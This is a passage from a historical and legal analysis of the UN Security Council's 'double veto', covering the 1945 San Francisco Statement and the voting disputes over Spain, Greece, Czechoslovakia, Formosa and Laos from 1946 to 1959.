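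Ross concluded that the exception for procedural matters was only "morally binding", because a permanent member could legally use the double veto on any question.

He saw the same weakness in the rule that a party to a dispute must abstain. The rule applies to disputes but not to what the Charter calls "situations", so someone has to decide which one is before the Council. If that decision is open to veto, a permanent member accused of something can veto the finding that there is a dispute and so keep its vote on the substance. Some Council members raised this danger in February 1946, when the Council was discussing British and French troops in Syria and Lebanon, and proposed that the Council settle in advance that the decision was procedural. The Council chose not to vote on the proposal.

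### Whether the Statement binds anyone

All this matters only if the Statement has legal force, and the conference never adopted it. Wouters and Ruys write that the other delegations found the broad veto and the double veto unacceptable, so the Statement is neither in the Charter nor attached to it.

The Americans had discussed whether the Statement would be binding while it was still a draft. On 26 May Representative Sol Bloom asked whether it would bind the United States for all time, and Stettinius said that it would. Bloom objected that it was only a four-power statement, and that a majority of the organisation could still decide against the four. Pasvolsky replied that the committee would presumably put the Statement in its report as a guide to its own interpretation, but might do something else. Later in the meeting, Vandenberg passed on a Venezuelan's question about how long the great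 powers would be bound by their Yalta agreements. Stettinius answered that all such commitments would end once the organisation was launched. He did not explain how the Yalta commitments could end while the Statement interpreting them remained binding.

Council members later took several positions on the Statement. The most far-reaching was that it is an agreed interpretation of the Charter and so determines how everyone's votes count. The argument is that the sponsors presented the formula as essential to creating the organisation and explained what it meant, and the committee adopted it a few days later with that explanation before it. One permanent member argued that without this interpretation the Charter might never have come into force. Ross did not think the Statement legally binding, but still thought that "the greatest weight" should go to a declaration on which the major powers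 had agreed.

Elected members replied that the Statement was not part of the Charter and that no organ of the conference had endorsed it as an interpretation. Rudzinski recounts that Eelco van Kleffens of the Netherlands similarly objected in June 1946 that the Council's president had applied the Statement instead of Article 27. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains a useful test for such cases. An instrument made by only some of the parties can count as part of a treaty's context if the other parties accepted it as related to the treaty.

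The thirty delegations that voted for the formula certainly knew of the Statement, but this is weak evidence that they accepted it. They had been told that the great powers would not join without the formula, and they could vote for it without accepting every explanation of it. The Statement is good evidence of what the sponsors meant by Article 27, but that does not make it a rule binding fifty governments.

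A narrower position is that the Statement binds only the five governments that subscribed to it. Some elected members conceded that it might bind those five but insisted that it had no status for anyone else. Wouters and Ruys, citing a 1953 article by Leo Gross, write that the permanent members have regarded it as binding on themselves but not on the other members. This oversimplifies the Council's first nine years, when, according to the United Nations digest, certain permanent members denied that it was a permanently binding agreement.

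The position also has a practical difficulty, because a Council vote cannot pass for the elected members and fail for the permanent ones. Suppose that nine members vote to treat a proposal as procedural and one permanent member votes against. If the president follows the Statement and rules that the motion has failed, the elected members may challenge the ruling. In the old Council, the six elected members were one vote short of the seven needed to overrule it, even if no veto applied, so the ruling would stand if all five permanent members kept to the Statement. But if the president was an elected member who ignored the Statement and ruled that the motion had passed, overruling that would also take seven votes, and the permanent members would need two elected members to join them. The legal effect of the Statement would then depend on whose turn it was to preside. Since the enlargement of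 1966, the elected members have been able to overrule a president alone, provided an ordinary majority is enough.

The permanent members who denied that they were bound in perpetuity called the Statement an expression of "general attitude", a phrase from its opening paragraph, which describes the sponsors' attitude to the unanimity of the permanent members. Other parts of the text support their view. In paragraph 9 the sponsors explain that they could not accept majority decisions "in the present condition of the world", a reason that may cease to apply. Much of Part I is also advocacy, to which a government can hardly bind itself. Stassen had complained in May that the draft argued for the Yalta formula as well as interpreting it, and Dulles wanted to cut about a third of the draft for this reason.

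In Part II, by contrast, the sponsors used the language of a rule, writing that the decision on the preliminary question "must be taken" by a particular majority. The governments that later preferred the phrase "general attitude" had also at times taken the Statement more seriously. In 1948 a French president of the Council relied on it to rule that a negative vote had decided the preliminary question. The same year, the United States complained that the Soviet Union had abused the Statement, which implies that the Statement had a proper use.

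The last objection relies on Article 103 of the Charter, under which members' Charter obligations prevail over their obligations under any other international agreement. Some members argued that if the Statement is an agreement among the five, it must give way to Article 27. Their opponents replied that the Statement interprets the Charter, so the two cannot conflict. This reply works where the meaning of Article 27 is in doubt, because one cannot identify a conflict without knowing what the article requires, but it fails where the Charter is clear. For example, if a permanent member used Part II to have a change in the rules of procedure classed as substantive, it would be contradicting Article 27(2), and Article 103 would apply. In practice, therefore, Article 103 leads to much the same result as the narrow reading of Part II, which is that a permanent member may invoke the Statement only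 in doubtful cases.

Legal scholars were as divided as the Council. Wouters and Ruys cite 1946 articles by Hans Kelsen and Gross for the debate over whether the Statement was an authentic interpretation and whether it bound the permanent members. They conclude that the controversy remains unresolved and that the Statement "may offer some guidance". SPERI's *Reform of UN Security Council must look to a ‘Weak Veto’*, a blog post from a political economy institute at the University of Sheffield, treats the Statement as securing the double veto, which is a stronger claim than the history supports. The most defensible view is that the Statement is strong evidence of the sponsors' intentions and commits the five governments that subscribed to it to some degree, but does not bind other governments.

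### Voting on how to vote

If the Statement does not bind the Council, the majority required for the preliminary question is unsettled again, and the Council cannot settle it by voting. Suppose that nine members, including four permanent ones, vote yes at every stage, and that a permanent member, P, and one elected member vote no. The Council votes on whether the proposal is procedural, then on whether that vote was procedural, and so on. If one assumes that any seven votes are enough at the last stage, the nine win there. That makes the previous vote procedural, so they win it too, and so on back to the proposal, which passes. If one assumes instead that the veto applies at the last stage, P wins there and at every earlier stage, and the proposal fails. Each assumption is consistent with all the votes that follow from it, so more voting cannot show which is right.

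The Council also needs a rule for what happens when it fails to classify a matter. Liang (1949), in *Notes on Legal Questions Concerning the United Nations*, quotes the Mexican president of the Council as saying in June 1946 that the Council must decide whether a question is procedural or substantive by seven votes, with the five permanent members concurring. Taken literally, this means that a divided Council can adopt neither classification. The president nevertheless treated the matter as substantive. The wording of Article 27 does not by itself justify this, because the veto there covers "all other matters", meaning matters that are not procedural, and the Council can fail to declare a matter procedural even when it is.

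A treaty can stop the regress at the first step by naming the majority needed to decide the preliminary question. Part II of the Statement names one, but the Statement is not part of the Charter, so anyone who dislikes the answer can dispute whether the Statement binds. Adding the same sentence to Article 27 as a fourth paragraph would have ended the argument about majorities, but it would also have given each permanent member control over which decisions it could veto.

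The opposite rule, under which any seven members decide whether a matter is procedural, would also end the regress. In 1948 a committee of the General Assembly recommended that the permanent members agree to it. The committee's report lists decisions that the Council should take by the votes of any seven members, whether or not the decisions are considered procedural, so that it would not first have to agree on how to classify them. But if any seven members could settle the preliminary question, they could declare a resolution imposing sanctions procedural and remove the veto where the great powers had insisted on it. Whichever majority the treaty names, one side can use the preliminary question to win a vote it would otherwise lose.

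A list of decisions reduces this danger because it leaves less to classify. Ross found such a list in the memoirs of Cordell Hull, Stettinius's predecessor as secretary of state. The original American draft required the permanent members' agreement on only four kinds of decision: the final terms of a settlement, the regulation of armaments, findings that there was a threat to the peace or a breach of it, and enforcement. A majority could have decided everything else, including investigations. Ross had the impression that the negotiators were so absorbed in whether a party could vote in its own case that they neglected the more important question of which decisions the veto should cover.

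Even with this list, members would have disagreed about borderline cases. In 1946 Poland proposed that the Council require states to break off diplomatic relations with Spain, as an enforcement measure. Most members were willing only to recommend the same step as a means of peaceful settlement. Under the American draft, the choice between calling it enforcement and calling it peaceful settlement could have decided whether the veto applied.

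The remaining option is to let someone other than the voting members decide whether a matter is procedural. The Council's president is not independent enough under the present rules, because the Council can overrule a presidential ruling and members can dispute the majority needed to do so. In August 1946 some members argued that overruling the president itself required the permanent members' agreement. The International Court of Justice is independent, but the Council has to decide to ask it for an advisory opinion, and the Charter does not specify whether that decision is procedural. A treaty could instead let any member take the question straight to a court whose answer is final. Had the Charter done this, the permanent members would have had to let judges decide where their veto applied, which they had only just managed to agree on among themselves in June 1945.

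## The double veto in use and the attempt to list procedural matters, 1946–1949

The Council first voted on a preliminary question on 26 June 1946, and it held three more such votes in the next two years. In three of the four cases, over Spain, Greece and Czechoslovakia, eight members thought a proposal was procedural, but the president treated it as substantive because a permanent member had voted against calling it procedural. The other case, in August 1946, concerned membership applications. Only five members thought that proposal was procedural, two short of the seven needed, so the result did not depend on a veto.

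The United Nations digest of the Council's early practice gives these figures:

| Proposal | President's country | Is it procedural? (yes–no–abstaining) | Permanent members voting no | Which vote came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep Spain on the Council's list, 26 June 1946 | Mexico | 8–2–1 | 2 | The proposal |
| Postpone two membership applications, 29 August 1946 | Poland | 5–4–2 | 4 | The preliminary question |
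| Ask the Assembly to take up the Greek frontier, 15 September 1947 | Soviet Union | 8–2–1 | 1 | The proposal |
| Set up a committee to hear evidence on Czechoslovakia, 24 May 1948 | France | 8–2–1 | 1 | The preliminary question |

### Spain and Canada

The Council had been arguing since April 1946 over what to do about Franco's government in Spain. The resolution of 26 June would only have kept the question on the list of matters before the Council. Nine members voted for it and two, including the Soviet Union, voted against. The Council's Mexican president ruled that the resolution had passed.

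The Soviet delegate objected that the preamble contained conclusions of the kind the Council reaches under Chapter VI of the Charter, on peaceful settlement, which in his view made the whole resolution substantive. Supporters replied that only the operative part, which sets out what the Council will do, determines the majority required. If preambles never count, a majority can get round the veto by attaching any finding it likes to a routine decision, but if they always count, a permanent member can veto a routine decision because of one careless sentence.

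The president then called a vote on his ruling that the question was procedural. Eight members supported the ruling, two permanent members opposed it, and one member abstained. Only one permanent member had opposed the resolution itself, so another must have voted for the resolution and then against calling the question procedural. That government presumably wanted this resolution to pass but also wanted to keep its veto over similar ones.

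The president reasoned that all five permanent members had to agree before a matter could count as procedural, so he concluded that the Council had overruled him. An elected member said the vote had upheld the ruling. The elected member was right under the text of rule 30, because a ruling stands unless the Council overrules it, and only two members had voted against this one.

The veto may have had little practical effect. American officials drafting additions to the Council's rules later that year wrote in the State Department's *United States Proposals for Rules of Procedure of the Security Council* that, under rule 10, an item the Council is considering stays on the agenda unless the Council votes to remove it. If they were right, the Spanish question would have remained before the Council anyway, and the Soviet Union had mainly defeated the preamble.

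Two weeks later, under the same president, the Soviet Union lost a similar argument. Canada belonged to the UN's Atomic Energy Commission but not to the Council, and on 10 July it asked to take part when the Council considered the Commission's first report. Nine members agreed, the Soviet Union voted against, and one member abstained. The Soviet delegate claimed the matter was not procedural. Other members pointed out that Article 31, on inviting non-members, is under the heading "Procedure", and that the San Francisco Statement lists invitations among procedural decisions. The president declared the proposal adopted and invited the Canadian representative to the table.

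The Soviet Union had a weaker case here than over Spain, since it had subscribed to the Statement. But on the president's reasoning of 26 June, it could still have defeated a motion to treat the invitation as procedural. Its delegate only reserved the right to return to the question, and the Council held no preliminary vote. A double veto therefore depended on a permanent member's willingness to press its objection, as well as on the rule about majorities.

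### Two applications for membership

On 29 August 1946 the Council considered a motion to postpone its decision on admitting Albania and Mongolia until it next dealt with membership. The Council's Polish president ruled that the motion was procedural. At a permanent member's request, he asked those who agreed to raise their hands. Five members did, two abstained, and four permanent members voted against. At least three of those four must have been Western powers or China, so the Soviet Union was not alone in wanting to keep borderline matters from being classed as procedural.

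The president announced that the Council had decided to treat the motion as substantive. He also ruled that calling it procedural would have required the agreement of all the permanent members, but the ruling made no difference because there were only five votes in favour.

The objection to his announcement was that he had already ruled the motion procedural. Under rule 30, his opponents needed a majority to overrule him, but they had only four votes. Some members added that an effective challenge required the concurring votes of all five permanent members. Any permanent member that agreed with a ruling could then have protected it from the other ten members by voting against the challenge. The president kept to his interpretation and invited anyone who disagreed to challenge it. Two elected members said they disagreed, but nobody pressed for a vote.

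The Council did not treat this as a precedent. From 1947 onwards it adopted several motions to postpone discussion of an item even though a permanent member voted against them.

### The Greek frontier

Article 12 of the Charter bars the General Assembly from making recommendations on a dispute while the Council is dealing with it, unless the Council requests them. In September 1947, after Soviet vetoes had blocked action on the fighting along Greece's northern frontier, the Council considered a resolution asking the Assembly for recommendations.

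The United States held that the resolution was procedural. Supporters argued that it concerned relations between UN organs and took no position on the merits of the dispute. Opponents said that procedural matters covered only the Council's internal procedure, and that the importance of the step also had to be considered. The American position had changed since the previous autumn. The State Department draft had classed relations with other organs as procedural but expressly excluded a decision to refer a matter from the Council to the Assembly.

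The Soviet delegate was president that month. He announced that the veto applied and ruled that the Council could not vote on the resolution until it had decided whether the resolution was procedural. The Council overruled him on the order of voting by eight votes to two, with one abstention. It then voted nine to two for the resolution, but he declared it rejected because the Soviet Union, a permanent member, had voted against it. When the United States challenged this, he called a vote on the proposal that the matter was procedural. Eight members voted for the proposal, but he declared it rejected because the Soviet Union had again voted against.

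He added that his ruling would stand until the Council overruled him. Nobody challenged it, although eight members had overruled him earlier in the same meeting.

The double veto had blocked one way of handing the dispute to the Assembly, but the majority had another. Later in the meeting the Council removed the Greek question from its list and sent the documents to the Assembly, again over a permanent member's negative vote. Nobody disputed that taking an item off the list was procedural. The majority had to give up the Council's own role in the dispute, but once the Council was no longer dealing with it, Article 12 did not prevent the Assembly from making recommendations.

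### Czechoslovakia and the six votes

After the Communists took power in Prague in February 1948, Chile proposed that the Council appoint a sub-committee to hear evidence and testimony about the takeover. Its draft stated that the appointment would not prejudice later decisions under Article 34, which gives the Council its power to investigate. This was an attempt to present the committee as something less than an investigation, which mattered because a permanent member's negative vote had defeated a commission of investigation on the Greek border in September 1946.

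On 24 May 1948 the Council's French president proposed to take the preliminary question before the vote on the draft. He explained that otherwise he would have to interpret the result himself, and his interpretation might not match the majority's view. He asked whether the vote on the draft should be procedural. According to Liang, Argentina, Belgium, Canada, China, Colombia, Syria, the United Kingdom and the United States voted yes, the Soviet Union and Soviet Ukraine voted no, and France abstained.

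The president relied on the San Francisco Statement to rule that the Soviet vote had defeated the motion and that the draft was therefore substantive. Four elected members challenged him because they did not accept the Statement as binding. He invoked rule 30 and asked those who objected to his interpretation to raise their hands.

Six members voted for the challenge to the ruling: Argentina, Belgium, Canada, China, Colombia and Syria. The Soviet Union and Ukraine supported the ruling, while France, the United Kingdom and the United States abstained. The ruling stood because the Council needed seven affirmative votes for any decision, including a procedural one.

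The British and the Americans had just voted that the draft was procedural, and either could have supplied the seventh vote needed to overrule the president. Their abstentions are consistent with the American position in these debates that the Soviet Union was abusing Part II of the Statement but that Part II had a proper use. Voting to overrule the president would have come close to denying that the Statement had any force.

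A seventh vote might not have ended the dispute either, because members could then have argued about whether the Soviet vote against overruling the president was itself a veto. The votes of May 1948 did not settle that point, but the Council's earlier vote on the Greek question suggests that it was not. The Council had overruled the Soviet president on the order of voting, although his own delegation was almost certainly one of the two that supported his ruling.

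The Chilean draft failed despite a nine-to-two vote in its favor. France voted for it after the French delegate had ruled that a Soviet vote against the draft could defeat it.

The presidents had applied rule 30 in opposite ways. In June 1946 the Mexican president asked who supported his ruling that a matter was procedural. Eight members did, and he declared himself overruled. In May 1948 the French president asked who opposed his ruling that a matter was substantive. Six members did, and he declared it upheld. If the Mexican president had asked who opposed his ruling, only two members would have done so, and the Spanish resolution would have passed. The French president would have had only two votes in favour if his ruling had needed support.

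### Which vote should come first

The Council voted first on the proposal in the cases of Spain and Greece, and first on the preliminary question in the cases of the membership applications and Czechoslovakia. Those who wanted the preliminary question decided first argued that members would then know what majority the proposal needed. They also relied on the word "preliminary", which comes from the Statement. Their opponents saw no reason to classify a proposal unless the result depended on it.

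The order also affects which side needs seven votes. If the Council votes on the proposal first, the president must announce whether it has passed. Those who favoured this order considered the announcement a ruling under rule 30, so if the president declared the proposal adopted, it would take seven votes to overturn that ruling. If the Council votes on the preliminary question first, the proposal's supporters must carry a motion that the matter is procedural, and a permanent member can try to veto that motion. Voting on the proposal first therefore helps the majority when the president agrees with them.

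Some permanent members argued that the Council's president could not rule on whether a matter was procedural. They said a president could rule only on a point of order, which had to concern procedure, and they distinguished such a ruling from an opinion. In their view, the Council had to decide the question by a vote in which all the permanent members agreed. The Soviet president used the distinction between a ruling and an opinion in September 1947. When the United States told him that he had already ruled on the nature of the Greek resolution, he replied that he had only stated an opinion.

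In these four cases the order of voting made no difference to the result. Over Spain, the president declared the resolution adopted, but he then let the Council vote on whether he was right and required every permanent member to agree with him. That gave up the advantage of voting on the proposal first. Over Greece, the president supported the veto from the start.

### The first attempts at a list

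The General Assembly cannot change the Council's voting rules by resolution, but it can make recommendations. In resolution 40(I) of 13 December 1946, it asked the permanent members to ensure that the veto did not prevent the Council from reaching decisions promptly. It also recommended that the Council adopt practices, consistent with the Charter, to reduce the difficulties of applying Article 27.

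In their paper of that autumn, the Americans had already proposed a new rule listing thirteen kinds of procedural decision, with reasons for most of them. The list included whether to meet in private, how to handle credentials, whom to invite, and whether to create committees. The last entry covered every other decision that did not involve "direct measures", a phrase from paragraph 1 of the San Francisco Statement. Like that paragraph, this entry reversed the default in Article 27.

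The same draft set out how to decide whether a Council member was a party to a dispute and so had to abstain. The president would rule, and the ruling would stand unless seven members decided otherwise, with no veto. The U.S. State Department reasoned that no single member should be able to block the Charter's duty to abstain. That reasoning applies equally to Article 27(2), which exempts procedural matters from the veto, but the draft contained no similar method for deciding whether a matter was procedural.

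The Council discussed the Assembly's resolution on 27 August 1947, nearly eight months after receiving it (United Nations, *Security Council Official Records*, 1947). The Council's Syrian president, Faris el-Khouri, warned that rules of procedure could not override the Charter. He thought the only sure remedy was to amend Article 27, and suggested confining the veto to threats to the peace, breaches of the peace, aggression and enforcement. The American delegate, Herschel Johnson, praised the permanent members' new practice of abstaining to let the majority prevail. He made the more modest proposal that the Council refer the parts of the resolution addressed to it to its Committee of Experts, where the American member would put forward draft rules.

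Gromyko said the resolution was unnecessary and would make matters worse. He thought talk about the veto had become a kind of fashion and the American proposals were essentially an attempt to revise the Charter. Johnson denied this, saying that the United States did not want to abolish the veto, but that the Charter should be a living organism rather than "a static piece of granite".

Gromyko's criticism fits the last entry in the American draft of 1946, which would have made the procedural vote the default. It is less convincing against most of the other entries, which covered matters that the Statement already listed or that the Council already decided by a procedural vote. The Council referred the resolution to the Committee of Experts, which never submitted recommendations.

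### The Interim Committee's study

On 21 November 1947 the Assembly passed resolution 117(II), which gave the problem to its Interim Committee, a body that met between the Assembly's sessions. The Assembly also told the Committee to consult any committee the Council might appoint for the purpose. When the resolution reached the Council in December, a permanent member voted against putting it on the agenda. That vote was procedural, so the item went on the agenda anyway. But the Council only recorded that it had received the resolution, and the consultations never took place.

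The Soviet Union and its allies boycotted the Interim Committee, which they considered illegal. The sub-committee that did the detailed work had seventeen members, including the other four permanent members of the Council.

The United States now proposed much more than it had in 1946. The State Department's *United States Proposals to the Interim Committee on the Problem of Voting*, circulated in March 1948, listed thirty-one kinds of decision that any seven members should be able to take. These included admitting new UN members, investigating a dispute and recommending how to settle it. In 1945, the United States had told the small states that it would not join the UN without a veto over most of these decisions. By 1948 it could usually find a majority in the Council and had less need of a veto.

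The eighth item on the American list was the preliminary question of whether a matter is procedural. The United States was thus proposing to reverse Part II of the San Francisco Statement. Philip Jessup, who presented the list, called it strictly provisional.

The sub-committee worked from a longer list, prepared by the UN Secretariat, of ninety-eight decisions that the Council had taken or might take. The Interim Committee's United Nations report of July 1948 set aside a few on which the Charter or the Court's Statute already specified the majority, and reached four kinds of conclusion about the rest:

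| Conclusion | Example |
|---|---|
| The decision is procedural | Postponing a vote on a membership application |
| Any seven members should decide, whether or not the decision is procedural | Recommending a state for membership |
| No recommendation | Suspending or expelling a member |
| Too broadly worded to classify | Acting on the Assembly's recommendations about disarmament |

The Committee classed a decision as procedural if it fell under the Charter articles headed "Procedure", concerned the Council's internal functioning, or concerned its relations with other UN organs, including requests for their help. It also included decisions closely analogous to these, and the steps needed to reach or carry out a procedural decision. It reasoned that if a permanent member could veto an indispensable step, the decision would be procedural only in name.

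For the second group, the Committee asked whether the Council would work better if any seven members could decide. It stated that its answer implied no view on whether the decision was procedural. Its members disagreed, for example, about why the veto should not apply to admitting new states. Australia thought the Council's recommendation was procedural, while Argentina, Greece and Iraq thought that admission belonged to the Assembly's powers. They could all accept a majority of seven without settling which argument was right.

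This approach avoided the preliminary question but needed the permanent members' cooperation, because the Assembly could only ask them not to use a veto that Article 27(3) gave them. The proposal to let any seven members settle the preliminary question also depended on the permanent members' agreement.

The Committee made even less progress on suspension and expulsion. Argentina, Australia and Turkey thought a recommendation to suspend a member was procedural. Others replied that it was an additional sanction on a state against which the Council had already taken enforcement measures, so it should require the permanent members' agreement. Still others said the Council had already made the important decision when it approved those measures, and the suspension merely followed from it. The members also raised, but did not settle, the question of whether a Council member facing suspension should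 vote on its own case.

Norway proposed instead that the Council ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion when its members disagreed about certain questions, including whether a matter fell within a state's domestic jurisdiction. China objected that the Council might not be able to wait. Norway answered that a chamber of five judges could handle urgent cases by summary procedure, but some delegates doubted that the Court's Statute allowed this for advisory opinions. The United States and Argentina thought Norway's proposal was outside the Committee's terms of reference, and the Committee did not adopt it as a general rule.

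### Resolution 267(III)

China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States turned the report into a draft resolution, which the Assembly adopted as resolution 267(III) on 14 April 1949. The resolution kept the Committee's distinction between decisions it considered procedural and decisions it wanted freed from the veto whatever their nature. The Assembly recommended that Council members treat thirty-five decisions, listed in an annex, as procedural. For the second group, it asked the permanent members to agree among themselves not to use the veto when a proposal had seven votes. It also recommended that they consult one another before important decisions.

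The sponsors proposed to call some routine decisions procedural, such as approving the Council's annual report to the Assembly. They also included decisions that had been central to the recent disputes. One was asking the Assembly for a recommendation on a dispute before the Council, as the majority had tried to do over Greece. Another was creating subsidiary organs, appointing their members and defining their tasks. Treating this as procedural would have helped the supporters of the Czechoslovak committee.

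The main criticism in the committee debate of 2 December 1948 came from Yugoslavia, which had broken with Moscow that summer but still defended the Soviet position on the veto. According to the United Nations (1948) record, its delegate, Aleš Bebler, objected that the Council's majority could send any security dispute to the Assembly, where no state had a veto, and that it could set up commissions and send them to every communist country.

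Bebler was right about the first consequence, although the majority had already taken the Greek question to the Assembly without this resolution. In his second objection, he raised a problem that the list did not solve. As with the San Francisco Statement, a permanent member could accept that creating subsidiary bodies was procedural and still raise the preliminary question about an investigative committee.

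He also defended the veto in principle, using an article by a New York lawyer, Alexander Sack. In a national parliament the majority is elected by the people and answers to them, but UN members are sovereign states with one vote each, whatever their population. Sack argued that the Charter allows for this by giving the Assembly majority voting but limited powers over peace and security, and giving the Council wider powers but requiring the great powers to agree. This is a serious argument against letting a majority impose sanctions, but it has much less force when the decision is whether to approve an annual report.

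Bebler counted twenty-seven Soviet vetoes by then, twelve of them on membership applications. The Committee had placed admission among the decisions on which the permanent members would have to give up the veto voluntarily. So even full compliance with the list of thirty-five would not have affected the most frequent use of the veto.

The Council received the resolution but did not debate it. The five permanent members met to discuss it in October 1949, and on the 10th the American president of the Council reported the outcome. Neither the Soviet Union nor the other four, which had sponsored the resolution, had changed position on limiting the use of the veto. The five agreed only that they should consult each other before important decisions, and they promised to meet again to arrange this.

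## Two presidential rulings that set the double veto aside, 1950 and 1959

After the permanent members failed to agree in October 1949, any of them could still try to veto the answer to the preliminary question. Within a year, a British president of the Council overcame the double veto by using an ordinary rule about points of order. An Italian president did the same in 1959. In both cases, a permanent member voted against calling a matter procedural, but the president ruled that it was procedural and the decision took effect.

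### How a ruling shifts the burden

A point of order is a member's objection to the way a meeting is running. Under rule 30, the president must rule on it immediately. If a member challenges the ruling, the president must submit it to the Council for an immediate decision, and the ruling "shall stand unless overruled". The rule doesn't specify a majority for overruling, but a challenger needed at least seven votes because the old Council of eleven required that many for any decision.

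Suppose again that nine members consider a proposal procedural, while a permanent member, P, and one elected member disagree. If the Council votes on a motion that the proposal is procedural, P can try to veto the motion. If the president instead rules that the proposal is procedural, P needs seven votes to overturn the ruling and has only two. Its veto no longer helps, because a "no" on the motion to overrule would be a vote to keep the ruling.

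| What the Council votes on | Who must find seven votes? | Can P's "no" defeat them? |
|---|---|---|
| A motion that the matter is procedural | Those who think it procedural | Yes, if Part II of the San Francisco Statement applies |
| A challenge to a ruling that it is procedural | P and its supporters | No, P needs the challenge to pass |
| A challenge to a ruling that it is substantive | Those who think it procedural | Disputed |

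A president's ruling can stand without a majority behind it. In a Council of eleven, five members who decline to vote for a challenge are enough to defeat it, because the other six are one vote short, as the challengers were in 1948. In the present Council of fifteen, seven are enough. If overruling a president also required the agreement of all the permanent members, as some argued in 1946, P's position would be even worse.

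A majority large enough to pass a proposal can therefore always protect a ruling that the proposal is procedural. If seven of the eleven members vote for it, only four are left to overrule the president. With a willing president, the same seven could in principle declare sanctions procedural and impose them over a veto, and nothing in rule 30 prevents this. According to the United Nations digest, members who defended the rule's use pointed out that it does not distinguish between the circumstances in which a member may challenge a ruling.

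The limit has to come from the Charter, because the Council wrote rule 30 for itself and cannot use it to remove a veto that the Charter grants. A president's ruling is well supported when the Charter already makes a matter procedural, but much weaker when the only argument for it is that the majority agrees.

### Formosa, September 1950

In August 1950 the People's Republic of China complained to the Council of an armed invasion of Taiwan, then usually called Formosa. The Nationalist government still held China's seat. Ecuador proposed inviting a representative of the People's Republic to attend the meetings held on the complaint from 15 November onward. On the morning of 29 September, seven members voted for the resolution, three voted against and one abstained.

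Two of the three negative votes came from permanent members, China and the United States. The United States thought the invitation neither appropriate nor desirable. If the resolution was substantive, either country's vote was enough to defeat it.

The Council turned to the preliminary question that afternoon. The record of the UN Security Council's *507th Meeting* (1950) shows that the Chinese delegate, Tsiang, had stronger support from precedent than the result suggests. He pointed out that earlier vetoes had also concerned small steps. The Council had been deciding only whether to keep an item on its list in the Spanish case, and only whether to create a committee to gather evidence from people it could reach in the Czechoslovak case. He added that the Soviet delegate had called an invitation to North and South Korea a question of substance as recently as 4 August. If those members could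 treat such steps as substantive, he argued, China could too.

When others cited the General Assembly's list of procedural decisions against Tsiang, he replied that the list did not cover a second representative from the same country. He also asked whether all five permanent members had accepted the Assembly's recommendations, arguing that a restraint could not bind any one of them unless it bound them all. In August he had argued that the People's Republic had no right to bring the complaint, but he had not tried to veto its inclusion in the agenda, because he accepted that the veto did not apply there.

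Aleš Bebler of Yugoslavia, who had defended the veto in the Assembly in 1948, now argued against Tsiang. He said that the right to decide whether a matter was procedural covered only doubtful cases, and that the Statement expressly listed invitations to the parties to a dispute as procedural. Sir Gladwyn Jebb, the British president, also relied on this narrow reading of Part II, agreeing that it could not undo what Part I had made clear.

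Jebb asked the Council whether it regarded the morning's vote as procedural. Nine members said yes, China said no, and Cuba abstained. He declared the proposal adopted. Tsiang read out the sentence of Part II that requires the permanent members' concurring votes and said the proposal had failed. Jebb answered that nine members had thought the vote procedural for reasons patently valid to "all reasonable people". He added that if one member could override them, the precedent might impede the whole work of the United Nations. He therefore ruled that the vote was procedural.

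Tsiang called the ruling *ultra vires* (beyond the president's powers) and proposed asking the International Court of Justice whether China's claim to a veto was justified in view of the Statement and the Council's precedents. He said his government would accept the Court's opinion even if it lost. He called this a great concession, since under the great powers' agreement no court could review a veto, and he did not ask the other permanent members to do the same. The invitation would not take effect until 15 November, so he thought there was time to get an answer.

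Two years earlier, China had objected to a Norwegian plan to use advisory opinions in other disputes, arguing that the Council might not be able to wait for them. But Tsiang's offer to refer the question to the Court deserved more attention than it got, because it would have let judges decide the classification and it came from the government that stood to lose its veto. The majority was unlikely to accept his condition that the question remain open until the Court had answered. Jebb treated the referral as a separate matter to consider later, and the Council never sent the question to the Court.

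Jebb first took Tsiang's protest to mean that he thought the ruling arbitrary but was not challenging it. When Tsiang objected that the ruling could not stand while the Court considered it, Jebb treated this as a challenge and read out rule 30. Tsiang called the whole device "a clever but unsound manœuvre", because Jebb knew that he had seven votes to uphold his ruling. Jebb did not need those votes, since the ruling would stand unless seven members voted against it.

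The president asked those who wanted to overrule him to raise their hands, and nobody did. The official record gives no votes in favour, none against and no abstentions. Tsiang said he had not taken part because he considered the vote illegal. The ruling stood, and a representative of the People's Republic later spoke in the Council.

Ernest Gross, the American delegate, then explained why he had helped to make his own negative vote ineffective. He would have preferred to discuss the double veto in another context. But he suggested that the other members could regard the American view of it as disinterested, because the United States opposed the invitation. The United States was following the Assembly's 1949 recommendation, which it had sponsored. Its willingness to make its own vote ineffective was the strongest evidence in the debate that a member was applying a rule rather than just choosing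 a result.

Other votes are harder to interpret. Yakov Malik of the Soviet Union called Tsiang the representative of "the Kuomintang group" (the Kuomintang was the Nationalist party) and accused him of usurping China's place. On that view, Tsiang had no veto at all. Several other members of the majority, including the United Kingdom and India, had already recognised the government in Beijing. Jebb insisted that who represented China was irrelevant to the vote. He was legally right, but the dispute probably made a Chinese veto easier to disregard.

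### The American plan for Laos

The next case began on 4 September 1959, when the government of Laos accused North Vietnam of aggression across their common border and asked the United Nations for an emergency force. Both the United States and the Soviet Union had an interest in the conflict, and the Soviet Union was certain to oppose Western proposals in the Council.

According to Time magazine, the American ambassador, Henry Cabot Lodge, had told his staff months earlier to search the Council's records for a model of a veto-proof resolution. In a planning paper kept in *Laos 1959-1961* (1959), a folder of UN Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld's papers, American officials proposed that the Council create a subsidiary organ under Article 29. If the Soviet Union tried a double veto, they would ask the Council's president to rule on it, and they hoped other members would support the ruling.

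They took the operative wording almost entirely from the resolution on Spain of April 1946, which had created a sub-committee to examine statements and conduct "such inquiries as it may deem necessary". An earlier draft had mentioned Article 34, the Council's power to investigate, but Australia, the sponsor, removed the reference so that the sub-committee would fall under Article 29. The Australian delegate explained that the sub-committee would give the Council facts on which to base its own findings and recommendations, and would not make any itself.

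This precedent did not settle whether the veto applied to a body with such a mandate, although the American officials thought it had "established definitively" that the veto did not apply. Gromyko had abstained on the Spanish resolution because, he said, a negative vote would make its adoption impossible, so the Council never had to decide whether a Soviet vote against it would have been a veto. The officials knew this, and noted that the Netherlands and the United States had reserved their positions on Gromyko's remark. The reservations kept the American argument available for later use, but they did not show that the Council had accepted it.

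Washington privately intended the sub-committee to go to Laos as soon as possible, but because of the Spanish precedent, officials wanted to leave that decision formally to the sub-committee. The Australian delegate had explained in 1946 that the wording let such a body choose how, when and where to inquire. The resolution could therefore omit the trip, the part of the plan that most resembled an investigation.

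### The vote of 7 September 1959

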